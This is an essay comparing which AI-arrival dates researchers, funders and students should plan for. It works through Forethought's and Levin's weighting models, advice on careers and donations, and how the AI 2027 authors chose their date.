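An increase of 0.01 in V is worth 0.005 if the chance of avoiding takeover is 50%, and 0.0084 if it is 84%. Those chances match the Metaculus forecasts for AGI arriving in 2025–2029 and 2040–2059, if we treat all the existential risk in the forecasts as takeover risk. On that assumption, the same improvement is worth 1.7 times as much if AGI arrives in the later period.

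Forethought's *Supplement* (2025) uses the same product to compare the two kinds of work at a single date. If S is 80% and V is 10%, adding a percentage point to V does eight times as much good as adding one to S. MacAskill wrote in Forethought's *Better Futures* that figures like these were close to his views. The *Supplement* also predicts that governments and the public will spend far more on survival as the dangers become obvious, but not on most ways of raising V. If so, neglectedness is a weaker reason to favour early dates for work on V than for work on S, because others will put little effort into most ways of raising V whether AI arrives early or late.

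### What differs between 2027, 2035 and 2045

MacAskill and Taylor give two reasons to expect slower progress after full automation if it comes late. First, automated research can speed itself up through better software, better chip designs or greater chip production. Software is the fastest of these and probably the first that AI will automate, so rapid progress in 2027 would come mainly from software. Rapid progress later is more likely to depend on producing chips, which takes longer. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to find, full automation will come later and progress after it will be slower.

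Slower progress also gives institutions more warning of dangers other than takeover. Forethought thinks this helps most with dangers that nearly everyone would want to prevent if they saw them coming, such as pandemics, and least with the gradual corruption of people's values. By 2035 the world will also have used AI at today's level or better for years. That could improve government decisions and defences against disease, but it could also spread misinformation and help more people make biological weapons. Forethought weakly expects the benefits to be larger.

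A sudden jump in AI capabilities in 2027 might give one country a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival could resist it. A few people might then take control of that country. Taylor puts the risk of such a coup in a dominant United States at 22% for 2027, 10% for 2035 and 7% for 2045, because slower progress and better preparation make coups harder.

The risk of Chinese dominance counts against later dates. Taylor gives China a 10% chance of gaining a decisive advantage if AI research is automated by 2027, 30% by 2035 and 50% by 2045. Both authors think extreme concentration of power, with fewer than 20 people controlling nearly all of the world's resources, is about 50% likely if China dominates.

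A later date also means more years of exposure to engineered pandemics and great-power war before superintelligent AI can help prevent them. The effect of speed on the risk of war is less clear. Taylor suggests that very fast progress might give one side victory before the other thought of fighting, while very slow progress would leave time for treaties.

### The estimates, factor by factor

To estimate V, the paper assumes that nearly all of it comes from the chance of reaching a "near-best" future, which requires four things. People must avoid extreme concentration of power and other catastrophes. Enough of those in charge must have good-enough values, meaning values that would lead to a near-best future after careful reflection. That reflection must succeed, and it could fail if, for instance, people fixed their values too soon. Finally, people with different values must be able to strike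 bargains. The probability of each step is conditional on there being no takeover and on the earlier steps having gone well.

| Factor | Taylor 2027 | Taylor 2035 | Taylor 2045 | MacAskill 2027 | MacAskill 2035 | MacAskill 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
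| Good-enough values | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16.0% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| V as published | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.043 |
| V recomputed | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor's factors for 2045 multiply to 0.157, not the published 0.14, and MacAskill's multiply to 0.042, not 0.043. The corrections don't change the ranking, with 2035 best, then 2027, then 2045. But Taylor's published figures exaggerate the gap between 2035 and 2045, making 2035 worth 93% more when the factors imply 75%. For MacAskill, 2027 and 2045 are almost equal in value.

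Dividing the published value for 2035 by the one for 2027 gives 1.29 for Taylor and 1.54 for MacAskill. The unrounded values give 1.31 and 1.56. If work aimed at 2035 would cut takeover risk by one percentage point, work aimed at 2027 has to cut it by 1.29 or 1.54 points to do as much good. These ratios leave out the probability of each date.

These ratios are modest compared with some estimates of neglectedness. In the earlier examples, present effort reduced risk three times as much if AI arrived early. Dividing that by the unrounded ratios gives an early leverage of 2.3 or 1.9. At a 20% probability of early arrival, the early share falls from 43% to 37% or 32%, still well above 20%. Differences in the value of the future can reverse the preference for 2027 over 2035 only if effort reduces risk less than about one and a half times as much for arrival in 2027 as for arrival in 2035.

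MacAskill's V is about a quarter of Taylor's, mostly because he gives some weight to a narrow standard for good-enough values that only people broadly sympathetic to utilitarianism would meet. This hardly affects the choice between dates, because a factor that lowers V equally at every date cancels out. It matters more for the choice between work that raises V and work that reduces takeover risk. With S at 80%, raising V in 2035 by one point is worth as much as cutting takeover risk by about three points on Taylor's figures and about twelve on MacAskill's.

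### How easily the ranking could change

The authors admit that they could easily have ranked 2027 first if they had made their estimates on a different day. Adding six percentage points to each of Taylor's 2027 figures, except the one for other catastrophes, lifts 2027 above 2035, and five points are enough for MacAskill's. Few people could justify choosing 57% over 63% for a probability of this kind.

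Most of the gap between 2027 and 2035 comes from the last two factors, although Forethought names extreme concentration of power as the main thing that lowers the value of early worlds. If the last two factors were the same at both dates, the ratios would fall to 1.04 and 1.06. Part of MacAskill's figure for values does reflect concentration of power, in cases where slightly more than 20 people hold it. The last two factors also have the least evidence behind them. Taylor calls both numbers "illegible guesses", and MacAskill feels especially unsure about reflection. Taylor and MacAskill agree on the ranking, but that is not strong evidence for it, since they worked together with the same four factors.

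The years of exposure to catastrophe matter much less. The risk of catastrophe over the eight extra years would have to exceed 3% a year on Taylor's other figures, or 5% on MacAskill's, to cancel the advantage of 2035 over 2027. Their own estimates imply far less than 1%.

Another assumption, that only near-best futures count, affects the comparison between dates more than any single factor. Under it, a peaceful and prosperous world that falls well short of the ideal is worth almost nothing. If futures without takeover that miss the near-best are instead worth 0.5 on average, Taylor's probabilities give V as 0.61 for 2027, 0.64 for 2035 and 0.58 for 2045, and the ratio of 2035 to 2027 drops from 1.31 to 1.05. Anyone who would be fairly content with an ordinary good future can therefore ignore most of the difference between dates.

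V is also an average over all worlds without takeover, whereas work against takeover makes a difference only in worlds that would otherwise have had one, and those are probably worse run than average. Forethought illustrates this with two equally likely worlds. The well-run one has a V of 19% and a 2% risk of existential catastrophe, and the badly run one has a V of 1% and a 38% risk. The average V is 10%. But if someone's work has averted a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance that they are in the badly run world, so the expected V is only 1.9%.

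This correction could change the comparison between dates if the causes of the risk differ between them. Perhaps AI is dangerous in 2027 mainly because it improves so fast that even well-run worlds struggle. If the risk is 40% in the well-run world and 60% in the badly run one, the expected V after an averted takeover is 8.2%. If by 2035 only badly run worlds are in much danger, as in the original example, the expected V is 1.9%. Preventing a takeover would then be worth over four times as much in 2027. The numbers are invented, but such an effect could easily outweigh a ratio of 1.29 or 1.54.

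In a related adjustment, Taylor raises V for the early date, because a society that comes through a very fast transition has shown more competence than one that comes through a slow transition, and so may handle later problems better. The increase is not enough to put 2027 first.

### Whether a Chinese lead would be worse

MacAskill and Taylor first expected worlds with later arrival to be better, because worlds with early arrival seemed so chaotic. They became much less sure after considering that China's chances of leading might improve with time. This argument depends on two disputed assumptions, that China will gain ground and that a future led by China would be worse than one led by the United States.

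China's industrial strength supports the first claim. According to Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, China accounts for 54% of the world's industrial robot installations and adds more electricity capacity each year than all other countries combined. This will matter most if AI progress comes to depend on building chips and factories, as the authors expect at later dates. But policy could change the outcome. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) concludes that the West can keep its lead only if allied countries pool their demand and production. The essay *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse*, however, argues that China is too far behind in chips to catch up, and that AI which improves itself will probably make the American lead permanent. This argument is stronger for 2027 than for 2045, because by 2045 China may be able to make advanced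 chips itself.

The essay *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* defends the second claim. It concludes that a future under a Chinese Communist Party with superintelligent AI would miss most of its possible value, though it accepts that life there might be fairly pleasant. A government nobody could overthrow would have less reason to police speech, and AI might plan an economy without the disasters of the past. But the best futures may depend on moral ideas nobody has had yet, and a handful of leaders with permanent control would be less open to them than a liberal society. Taiwan shares much of China's culture and is far more liberal, which suggests that the problem is the system of government.

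Several readers were unconvinced. One slightly preferred a future led by the Party and doubted that Western government would survive advanced AI. Another, commenting on the more sceptical essay, pointed out that leaders in both countries have risen by seeking power, so an American president who controlled superintelligent AI might also use it to stay in office forever. *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?* asks what life under each system would be like for a citizen of neither country.

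Taylor already allows for an American coup but, more contestably, assumes that this risk falls to 7% by 2045 while the figure for China stays at about 50%. If a dominant China were no more likely than a dominant United States to end up with fewer than 20 people in control, and the other factors stayed the same, V would be 0.22 for 2027, 0.31 for 2035 and 0.20 for 2045. The value for 2045 would still be the lowest because Taylor also expects worse values and worse reflection then, partly because of China and partly because AI may be used to spread harmful ideas. If those two factors were as good in 2045 as in 2035, V for 2045 would be 0.32, about the same as for 2035.

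Doubts about the China assumption do not strengthen the case for early dates, because in this test the ratio of 2035 to 2027 rises from 1.31 to 1.44.

Who leads may also matter less if advanced AI arrives later. One commenter on the sceptical essay thinks people have barely examined whether advanced AI would give one country unassailable power. MacAskill puts the chance that any country gains such power at 90% for 2027 and 60% for 2045. Taylor's figures for the two countries add up to 95% for 2027 and 85% for 2045. If several countries remain powerful, a Chinese lead does not decide the values of the whole future.

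Geopolitics also affects the chance of avoiding takeover. *How good would a CCP-dominated AI future be?* argues that a Chinese lead would mean less work on safety, because fewer people in China deeply understand the risk and the lead would probably be narrow, with both sides racing. *China won't win the AI race but would it be much worse* argues the opposite, because a party preoccupied with keeping power has a strong motive to stop any AI that might escape its control. If the first view is right, S rises less between 2027 and 2045 than the Metaculus forecasts suggest, and there is less reason for work on V to favour late dates.

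### Raising V when survival is unlikely

The second product has another problem for people who think takeover is very likely. *Focusing on Flourishing Even When Survival is Unlikely* argues that if humanity has only a small chance of surviving, the worlds where it survives are strange. Terrorists may have destroyed the data centres, or civilisation may have collapsed before anyone could build the dangerous system. Such worlds are hard to predict and vary widely, and whatever saved them may also have wiped out the effects of earlier work.

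Moving power from AI companies to governments, for example, would probably raise V if humanity survived because governments were unusually wise, but would lower it if humanity survived because governments had blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI development. Someone who can't tell which is more likely doesn't know whether moving power this way does good or harm.

The problem is worst for early dates if early takeover is almost certain. The pessimist described earlier puts S at 5% for early arrival and 30% for the 2030s, so the same increase in V is worth six times as much in the 2030s, and it is easier to foresee what would bring it about. Response lag also counts against early dates. Forethought thinks work on V looks better if AGI is at least three years away.

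Even so, some work on V is better aimed at early dates. MacAskill and Taylor are unsure how the achievable increase in V changes with time, but by Taylor's figures, removing all risk of a coup in a dominant United States would raise V by about 0.052 in 2027, 0.019 in 2035 and 0.005 in 2045. Multiplying these gains by the Metaculus-based chances of avoiding takeover (50%, 72% and 84%) gives 0.026, 0.014 and 0.004. If a given effort removes the same fraction of the coup risk at each date, preventing American coups is worth nearly twice as much in 2027 as in 2035, and about six times as much as in 2045. A scenario about an American coup is therefore more useful with an early date, even for readers whose other work on V is better aimed at the 2040s.

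## Combining probability and leverage into one set of weights

*Timelines to what?* (June 2026) combines probability and leverage in a single set of weights. Its author, Trevor Levin, a programme officer in AI governance and policy at Coefficient Giving, starts with 15% of the weight on the years before 2029 and ends with 44% after adjusting for leverage.

### When the important decisions come

The 15% is the decision importance of the period before 2029, meaning its share of the decisions that shape AI's long-run effects, not the chance that AI arrives by then. Important decisions will come both before and after AI arrives, though Levin thinks people sometimes treat the arrival date as a deadline. Some of these decisions have probably been made already. Others will come shortly before or after companies build AI that could cause human extinction. If humanity survives, people will still have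 to decide how to use AI to improve and expand civilisation.

In a conversation with Levin, Greenblatt endorsed placing roughly 15% of decision importance before 2029, 25% in 2029–2032, 20% in 2033–2036 and 40% later. His arrival dates are earlier, and Levin summarises them as a 25% chance of full automation of AI research by September 2028 and a 50% chance by March 2031. Similarly, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt put the chance by the end of 2028 at a bit below 30%, up from about 15%. If decision importance is spread evenly across the years of each period, its halfway point is the end of 2034, almost four years after the median arrival date.

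Suppose AI has a 30% chance of arriving in 2028 and a 70% chance of arriving in 2034. If it arrives in 2028, half of the important decisions come before 2029. If it arrives in 2034, none do. Then only 15% of decision importance falls before 2029, which is half the 30% probability that AI arrives by then.

Levin describes his multipliers as applying to worlds with different timelines, but he applies them to the periods in which decisions fall. In the example, suppose present work does three times as much good if AI arrives in 2028. Tripling the weight of the whole early-arrival world, including its decisions from the 2030s, gives it 0.9 / 1.6, or 56% of the total. Tripling only the weight of decisions that fall before 2029 gives those decisions 0.45 / 1.3, or 35%. A team that sorts its scenarios by arrival date should use the 56%, because a decision made in 2030 about AI that arrived in 2028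 belongs in an early-arrival scenario.

### The multipliers

Levin replaces probability with decision importance in the leverage-weighting formula. He calls the result the DIAL distribution, for "Decision Importance, Adjusted for Leverage".

| Period | Decision importance | Multiplier | Product | Final share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15 | 3 | 45 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25 | 1 | 25 | 24% |
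| 2033–2036 | 20 | 1 | 20 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40 | 1/3 | 13.3 | 13% |

Levin justifies the multipliers by neglectedness and tractability. By tractability he mostly means nearsightedness, though he adds that work on a risk may be easier and more productive when the risk is immediate and concrete. The multipliers' sizes have much less support. Levin admits he got them by "crudely repurposing" the median answers to the internal survey that Coefficient Giving ran in 2024. He thinks the arguments for larger ratios are about as good as the arguments for smaller ones.

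The age of the survey also matters, because at least four years remained before 2029 in 2024 and only two remain now. A three-year project that could have finished in time then would finish too late if it started now. If half of present work would take effect too late for decisions before 2029, a multiplier of 3 falls to 1.5.

The next table keeps Greenblatt's decision importance and changes only the multipliers. The last two rows replace Levin's steps with a steady decline in leverage, based on the 10% and 25% annual growth rates for total work used earlier. Both rows treat the decisions in the four periods as if they came at the ends of 2027, 2030, 2034 and 2044.

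| Multipliers | Before 2029 | 2029–2032 | 2033–2036 | After 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 40% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1/3 (Levin) | 44% | 24% | 19% | 13% |
| 1.5, 1, 1, 2/3 | 24% | 27% | 21% | 28% |
| 3, 1, 1, 1 | 35% | 19% | 15% | 31% |
| 1, 1, 1, 1/3 | 20% | 34% | 27% | 18% |
| Leverage falls as work grows 10% a year | 29% | 36% | 20% | 15% |
| Leverage falls as work grows 25% a year | 46% | 39% | 13% | 3% |

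Halving the first multiplier and doubling the last moves the earliest period from first place to third. The years before 2029 therefore rank first only if their leverage is far higher than that of later years, and a repurposed survey can't establish that.

The steady decline also raises the weight on 2029–2032 from 24% to between 36% and 39%. Levin's multiplier drops from 3 to 1 on 1 January 2029 and stays there for eight years, but neglectedness probably doesn't change so abruptly. A team that expects leverage to fall gradually should put much more weight on those years than Levin does.

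Decision importance is just as uncertain as leverage. If a third of the 15% belongs to decisions that people have already made, only 10% can still be influenced, and Levin's multipliers give the years before 2029 34% of the weight. The November forecasts from Lifland and colleagues support a higher share. If they justify doubling the 15% to 30%, with the other periods shrinking in proportion, the years before 2029 get 65% of the weight. With the milder multipliers they get 43%, almost exactly Levin's result, which used a higher multiplier and a lower starting figure.

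### The master's degree

Levin applies the weights to someone choosing between an entry-level policy job and a two-year master's degree in public policy. The degree would run from January 2027 to December 2028. It would then make the person 40% more effective until the end of 2036, after which the rest of their CV would matter more. Levin assumes that their effectiveness doesn't change for any other reason.

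If AI arrives at the end of 2033 and work counts only until then, the job gives seven years of ordinary work. The degree gives five years at 1.4 times the effectiveness, equivalent to the same seven years. When Levin replaces the single date with a distribution of arrival dates, the degree comes out barely ahead.

The degree wins more clearly when the weights include decision importance. A simple score multiplies the person's effectiveness in each period by the share of decisions that falls in it, then adds the results. The job scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60. The degree scores nothing before 2029 and 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63 after that. Decisions after 2036 drop out because the degree no longer makes a difference.

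Adding leverage reverses the ranking. The job now scores 45 + 25 + 20 = 90, while the degree still scores 63. Levin compares the choice to fighting a fire, where it is better to arrive immediately with a weaker hose.

This reversal happens at any early multiplier above 1.2, because taking the degree gives up 15 times the multiplier and gains 0.4 × 45 = 18. At 1.5, the job is still better, by 67.5 to 63. At 3, the degree would have to make its holder twice as effective to break even. Someone can therefore doubt that the years before 2029 deserve 44% of the weight and still agree with Levin about the degree.

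The assumption that students achieve nothing while they study is more doubtful. In *Enough about AI timelines*, Elmore (2025), who leads the campaign group PauseAI US, describes people who rule out a PhD as if they could have no impact before finishing it. She points out that PhD students often have flexible hours and can organise other students, as she did for effective altruism at Harvard. In Levin's example, a student who achieved more than 60% as much while studying as they would have in the job would be better off taking the degree, even with a multiplier of 3.

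### Keeping the factors separate

Decision importance already reflects the probability of arrival, because early decisions matter most if AI comes early. A team that also multiplied importance by the arrival probabilities would count those probabilities twice.

The danger of early arrival is easy to count twice. Greenblatt says present work has more leverage over it partly because early arrival is more dangerous. But greater danger also makes the decisions of that period more important, and his 15% may already include some of that importance. If a team raised Levin's first multiplier from 3 to 6 because early arrival seemed twice as dangerous, the share of weight before 2029 would rise from 44% to 61%. If the 15% already allowed for the danger, the whole increase would be double counting.

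An estimate of decision importance should stay the same if we imagine that the reader can't influence any of the decisions, because influence belongs in the multiplier. If the estimate falls, it already includes some leverage. Levin reports only Greenblatt's totals, so nobody else can run this check on them.

### Why the verdicts differ

Delaney suggests planning for roughly the 30th percentile of arrival dates, the date by which AI has a 30% chance of having arrived. Half of the weight falls on the earliest 30% of arrivals if their leverage averages about 2.3 times that of later ones. Levin's weights reach their halfway point in early 2030, at the 22nd percentile of decision importance, or at the end of 2032, the 40th percentile, with the milder multipliers. Delaney's view of leverage is therefore close to Levin's but slightly more moderate.

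The calendar date still depends on which distribution is used. The 30th percentile is around March 2029 on Greenblatt's arrival forecast, around the middle of 2031 on his estimates of decision importance, and in the early 2030s on Ord's forecast. Delaney calls the rule "very simplistic" because a plan should in theory consider every date in proportion to its likelihood. A set of scenarios all placed at the 30th percentile would leave out most of the futures Delaney thinks possible.

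Greenblatt goes further and thinks most people should focus on early arrival. He puts only 15% of decision importance before 2029, but he also expects early-focused work to transfer better than late-focused work. In the earlier example, this multiplied the case for early work by 1.6. Levin's weights on their own favour later dates by 56 to 44, but an adjustment of that size would reverse the preference.

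Ord and Greenblatt disagree partly about probability. Ord puts the chance of arrival in the next five years at about one in five, while Greenblatt puts the chance of full automation of AI research over a similar period at about one in two. If both used a leverage of 3, early scenarios would get 43% of the weight under Ord's estimate and 75% under Greenblatt's. Their milestones differ, so these figures overstate the gap somewhat. They also disagree about leverage, since Ord puts more trust in projects that need many years to grow.

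Another difference concerns what other people are already doing. Ord suspects that AI safety professionals focus too much on early arrival and governments too little, and wants a portfolio that covers the whole range of dates. Levin is not sure that the AI safety field's current allocation is far from the one his weights imply. If both are right about the field, the next researcher might do more good by working on late arrival, even though early arrival deserves a large share overall. Settling this requires the survey of current effort that Delaney proposed.

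Greenblatt and Forethought disagree mainly about goals. MacAskill and Taylor recommend early dates for some work against AI takeover and much later dates for work to improve a future without takeover. Greenblatt is most sympathetic to the counterargument that a large share of work should have this second aim, and that such work has more leverage if AI arrives late. He doesn't currently accept either claim, but he is very uncertain. If he came to accept both, he could recommend later dates without changing his forecasts.

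### Advice by role

The recommendations for particular people mostly follow from how soon they can act and what they are trying to achieve.

| Role and aim | Arrival dates to focus on | Main reason | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff at frontier AI developers and in key government jobs | Very early | They already have influence | Delaney |
| Experienced researchers and policymakers working against takeover | Nearer 2027 than 2035 | They can start at once | Forethought |
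| Funders working against takeover | Nearer 2035 | Large sums take time to spend well | Forethought |
| People trying to improve a future without takeover | Around 2045 | Humanity is more likely to avoid takeover | Forethought |
| High-school students | Later dates | Their careers have not started | Delaney |

Forethought's advice covers only leverage, so readers have to add their own probabilities. Suppose a funder can do 1.5 times as much good if AI arrives in 2035 as if it arrives in 2027, and these are the only possible dates. The later date deserves more weight only if the chance of arrival in 2027 is below 60%. A funder who accepts the November forecasts might therefore agree with Forethought about leverage and still prepare mainly for 2027.

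Young people can adjust the weights for their own careers. In a reply to Elmore, Benjamin Todd says that people can get about ten times as much leverage by investing in skills, organisations or movements, which can easily make up for the risk of being too late. A student might expect to have three times her present influence in 2029–2032 and ten times as much after that. Multiplying Levin's products by these numbers puts 10% of her weight before 2029 and 74% after 2032. Few students will see their influence grow tenfold, but the example shows that one set of weights doesn't suit everyone.

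Another reply to Elmore suggests that people who plan to specialise in one US party should consider which party will hold the presidency when AI arrives. If Republicans hold it until January 2029 and each party has an even chance afterwards, about 58% of decision importance falls under a Republican president. Levin's multipliers raise this to 72%. This would strengthen the case for getting to know Republican officials rather than Democratic ones, though either party may control Congress at any of these dates.

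Funders disagree about whether AI's arrival is a deadline for giving. In Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*, a podcast from July 2026, MacAskill and Tom Davidson argue that most philanthropic money would do more good during the intelligence explosion, the period of very rapid progress after AI automates AI research, than before it. Investments might first grow 10 to 100 times in value, and donors could then spend the money on AI workers. MacAskill worries that the argument fails if giving money well requires years of practical experience that AI labour can't shorten.

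Manifund's *Contra MacAskill on saving money for the intelligence explosion* replies that new organisations do need those years. Manifund, a funding platform, reports that a draft by MacAskill suggested large donors might give 5% of their current philanthropic budget before the end of 2029. Manifund recommends 30% to 50%, partly because many future donors also own shares in AI companies. A donor with $1 billion might provide half of the relevant funding this year. If everyone's investments grow tenfold, the same donor will have $10 billion, but that will be only 1% of annual giving of $1 trillion.

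Even if both sides accept the same arrival date, they disagree about how much humans will still decide after it. MacAskill and Davidson expect donors to find valuable opportunities during the explosion, whereas Manifund fears that people will have lost much of their influence by then. If Manifund is right, more of the decision importance comes before or soon after arrival, and money saved for later is worth less.

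The case for waiting is much weaker for small donors, as MacAskill and Davidson acknowledge. In *Donation Timing Under Uncertainty About AI Timelines*, Dickens (2026) plans the giving of an individual who made money at a technology company. The donor wants to give an equal amount each year until the singularity, after which he assumes his money won't matter. If he knew it was ten years away, and ignored investment returns, he would give a tenth of his money each year. With an uncertain date, he risks leaving money unspent or running out too soon.

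### Actions that are useful at any date

Some actions are about equally useful whenever AI arrives, so the weights hardly affect their value. Suppose one action is worth 6 units of good at every date, while another is worth 10 if the decisions come before 2029 and 2 if they come later. The first is better unless the early period has more than half of the weight. It is therefore the better choice at both Greenblatt's 15% and Levin's 44%, but the second is better at the 65% that results from doubling early decision importance.

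Elmore thinks people should look for actions of this kind and spend less time on forecasts. She argues that a plan is probably too fragile if every small change in timelines alters it. She has seen people abandon projects that would peak in 2029 and spend months looking for something faster, which often turns out to be worse even in the short term. They overlook the good a project can do before its peak. She herself campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, which she thinks makes sense under a wide range of forecasts.

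Levin replied that many choices depend on dates. If the most important decisions are still ten years away, the people making them may not remember what campaigners said in 2025, so research and training may be worth more than publicity. Future AI systems may also differ too much from today's for current technical safety research to apply. These objections are strongest when the choice is between early and late decades. Another participant pointed out that a government facing mass unemployment or an existential risk needs much the same policies whether it has five years or seven.

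Even a campaign for a pause has to decide when to spend its money and how to prepare for warning shots. One reader asked Elmore about the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that pushing for a pause too early might spoil the chance of getting one when it matters most. She answered that people need time to get used to the idea, and that a warning shot will help the campaign mainly if they have already heard that a pause could prevent such events. If she is right, early campaigning increases later influence, so the same work serves both early and late arrival. But if early campaigning reduces the chance of a pause later, as Shulman's argument suggests it might, the campaign has to choose which dates to favour.

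## How the authors of AI 2027 and AI 2040 chose their dates

The *AI 2027* team chose 2027 because it was Kokotajlo's median forecast when they began writing. By the time his forecast changed, the draft was nearly finished and a new date would have required extensive rewriting. They did not give leverage as a reason for their choice. Their next scenario, *AI 2040*, has a late date because governments in the story deliberately delay superintelligence.

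### From first draft to publication

Lifland told AXRP that he wrote the first version of AI 2027 in early 2024, with some help from Kokotajlo. Lifland's own median for AGI at the time was 2038, eleven years after the date in the scenario, but the team wanted the scenario to represent Kokotajlo's view. Lifland later wrote that giving one person the final say seemed better than design by committee.

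In 2024, Kokotajlo thought that AI systems were already very good at most things except long tasks with many steps, and that companies had done little training aimed at those. He thought a few more tenfold increases in such training might be enough. He also knew of no benchmark on which AI would take until after 2027 to reach the top score if progress continued at the same rate.

The team finished a draft in December 2024 and spent the next few months editing it. In February 2025 Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028, mainly because of a forecasting argument that Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic were developing. *AI 2027* came out in April with the old date. The table gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians for AGI, taken from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AGI here means roughly AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive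 tasks, though some older statements used looser definitions.

| Date of forecast | Stage of the project | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | First draft begun | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | Full draft finished | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | Publication | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | Note on the most likely year added | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | Press reports of a delay | December 2030 | January 2035 |

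The way the team worked made the date hard to change. According to the foreword of *AI 2027*, they wrote the scenario one period at a time to the end, then scrapped it and started again. When each period follows from the one before, moving the arrival of AI by a year changes most of the later story. Lifland said that figures for computing power were fairly easy to adjust, but moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work. The team also finished its detailed timelines forecast late in the project, so the forecast mostly explained a date they had already chosen.

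Lifland has since said that it would probably have been reasonable to push for a date between his view and Kokotajlo's, which at publication would have meant 2029 or 2030. He didn't really consider it at the time because he found 2027 plausible enough and Kokotajlo was leading the project.

### The most likely year

When *AI 2027* launched in April 2025, nobody on the team had 2027 as their median. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, said so in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. He explained that the team had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". The other members had medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. Alexander suggested reading the story as "an 80th percentile fast scenario", meaning there was about a one in five chance of events moving at least that fast. Lifland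 has described it in almost the same way.

A detailed story tends to land near the most likely year because its writers leave out delays that are individually unlikely. One person compared this to planning a project that takes four months if you list the steps but six if you allow for things going wrong. Suppose AI will arrive in 2027 unless something delays it, and there are eight possible delays, such as a war or a strict new law. Each has a 10% chance of happening and would delay AI by a year. The chance of no delay is 0.9^8, or 43%, and the chance of exactly one is 38%. The most likely year is then 2027, but the median is 2028, which matches Kokotajlo's forecast at publication.

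Lifland recognised this problem. If some dramatic event has a 3% chance of happening each month, a writer who picks the likeliest outcome each month will never include one, even though there is a 60% chance of at least one in 30 months. He thinks the team probably should have included more surprises, although critics would then have called each one far-fetched.

Some readers thought it disingenuous to use the most likely year instead of the median. Lifland replied that any date between about the 15th and 85th percentiles seemed fine to him if the writers were open about it. Under Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, this rule would have allowed almost any date from 2028 to the 2040s, so a team that follows it still needs another reason to pick a particular year.

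### Whether leverage played a part

The reasons the team gave would have favoured different dates in April 2025.

| Possible motive | Evidence that it mattered | Date it favoured at publication |
|---|---|---|
| Best guess, taken as the median | Kokotajlo's median set the original date | 2028 |
| Most likely year | Alexander and Lifland both cite it | 2027 |
| Cost of rewriting | Alexander and Lifland both cite it | 2027 |
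| Warning that change could come very soon | Lifland gave it some weight | An early year |
| Leverage | No author cites it as a reason for the date | Depends on the ratio |

The date alone doesn't show which motive mattered. A team that set its scenario at the median of its leverage-weighted distribution would also choose the 20th percentile if it thought present effort did four times as much good in the earliest fifth of cases as in the rest. Someone with Lifland's forecast could therefore have arrived at 2027 by leverage weighting. The project's history is better evidence, because the date matched Kokotajlo's median when the work started. When his median later moved, the team kept the date because changing it would have taken a lot of work. If his median had been 2035 in January 2024, the first draft would probably have been set in about 2035.

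Kokotajlo knew the argument about leverage, since he had asked about it publicly in 2020. It may have influenced his decision to spend more than a year on a scenario at all. But when someone later asked whether the team had picked the date to frighten people or believed the timeline was that short, he said he had honestly believed it.

Of the motives for choosing a date, the wish to warn people is the closest to leverage. Lifland gave some weight to telling people that things "could get crazy very soon", but he isn't sure that this affected the date. Warning and leverage can also favour different years, because a warning is most useful where readers' beliefs are furthest from the truth, even if they can do little about the danger, while leverage is highest where they can do the most. If the public thinks arrival within two years is very unlikely, a story about 2027 may correct a large error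 but come too late for a new law to be passed.

Lifland came nearer to a leverage argument in the AXRP interview, when he discussed takeoff, the period from full automation of coding to superintelligence. His median estimate of its length was two years, but he gave about a 20% chance that it would last at least ten. He said that slow takeoffs were harder to analyse and felt less pressing "because we can do stuff about them later".

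This is a version of Delaney's point about switching plans, because only work on a slow takeoff can wait. Lifland's remark about analysis also resembles the argument from nearsightedness. But he was explaining what he focuses on, a year or more after the team chose 2027, and he was talking about the length of takeoff, not the arrival date. The two are linked in his model because early full automation of coding suggests that AI needs less computing power and fewer new ideas than expected, which also makes a fast takeoff more likely. A preference for studying fast takeoffs will therefore tend to produce scenarios with early dates, even if nobody chooses the dates for their leverage.

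### How readers took the date

AI 2027 reached far more people than the team expected. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with Kokotajlo, said millions of people had read the scenario, including Vice President JD Vance. Lifland called the response about a 90th-percentile outcome. He wrote elsewhere that because the team expected a smaller audience, they spent much of their time trying to attract readers and perhaps too little considering what would happen if they succeeded.

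Many readers took the title *AI 2027* as a forecast. Lifland said people focused on dates more than the team had anticipated, partly because of the name. He was pleased that many people now took early arrival more seriously, but some fixated on 2027 itself or were annoyed to learn that it wasn't the team's median. He had also wanted more work that built on the scenario. The team offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario, according to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, but Lifland found the entries less exciting than he had hoped.

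The same page describes an exercise in which players act out the scenario from April 2027, when a company has just built a superhuman coder. The team started there because it was the last point in the story that felt "anywhere close to a robust prediction", since governments might do many different things after that. Superintelligence arrives later that year, in the part of the story the team trusted less.

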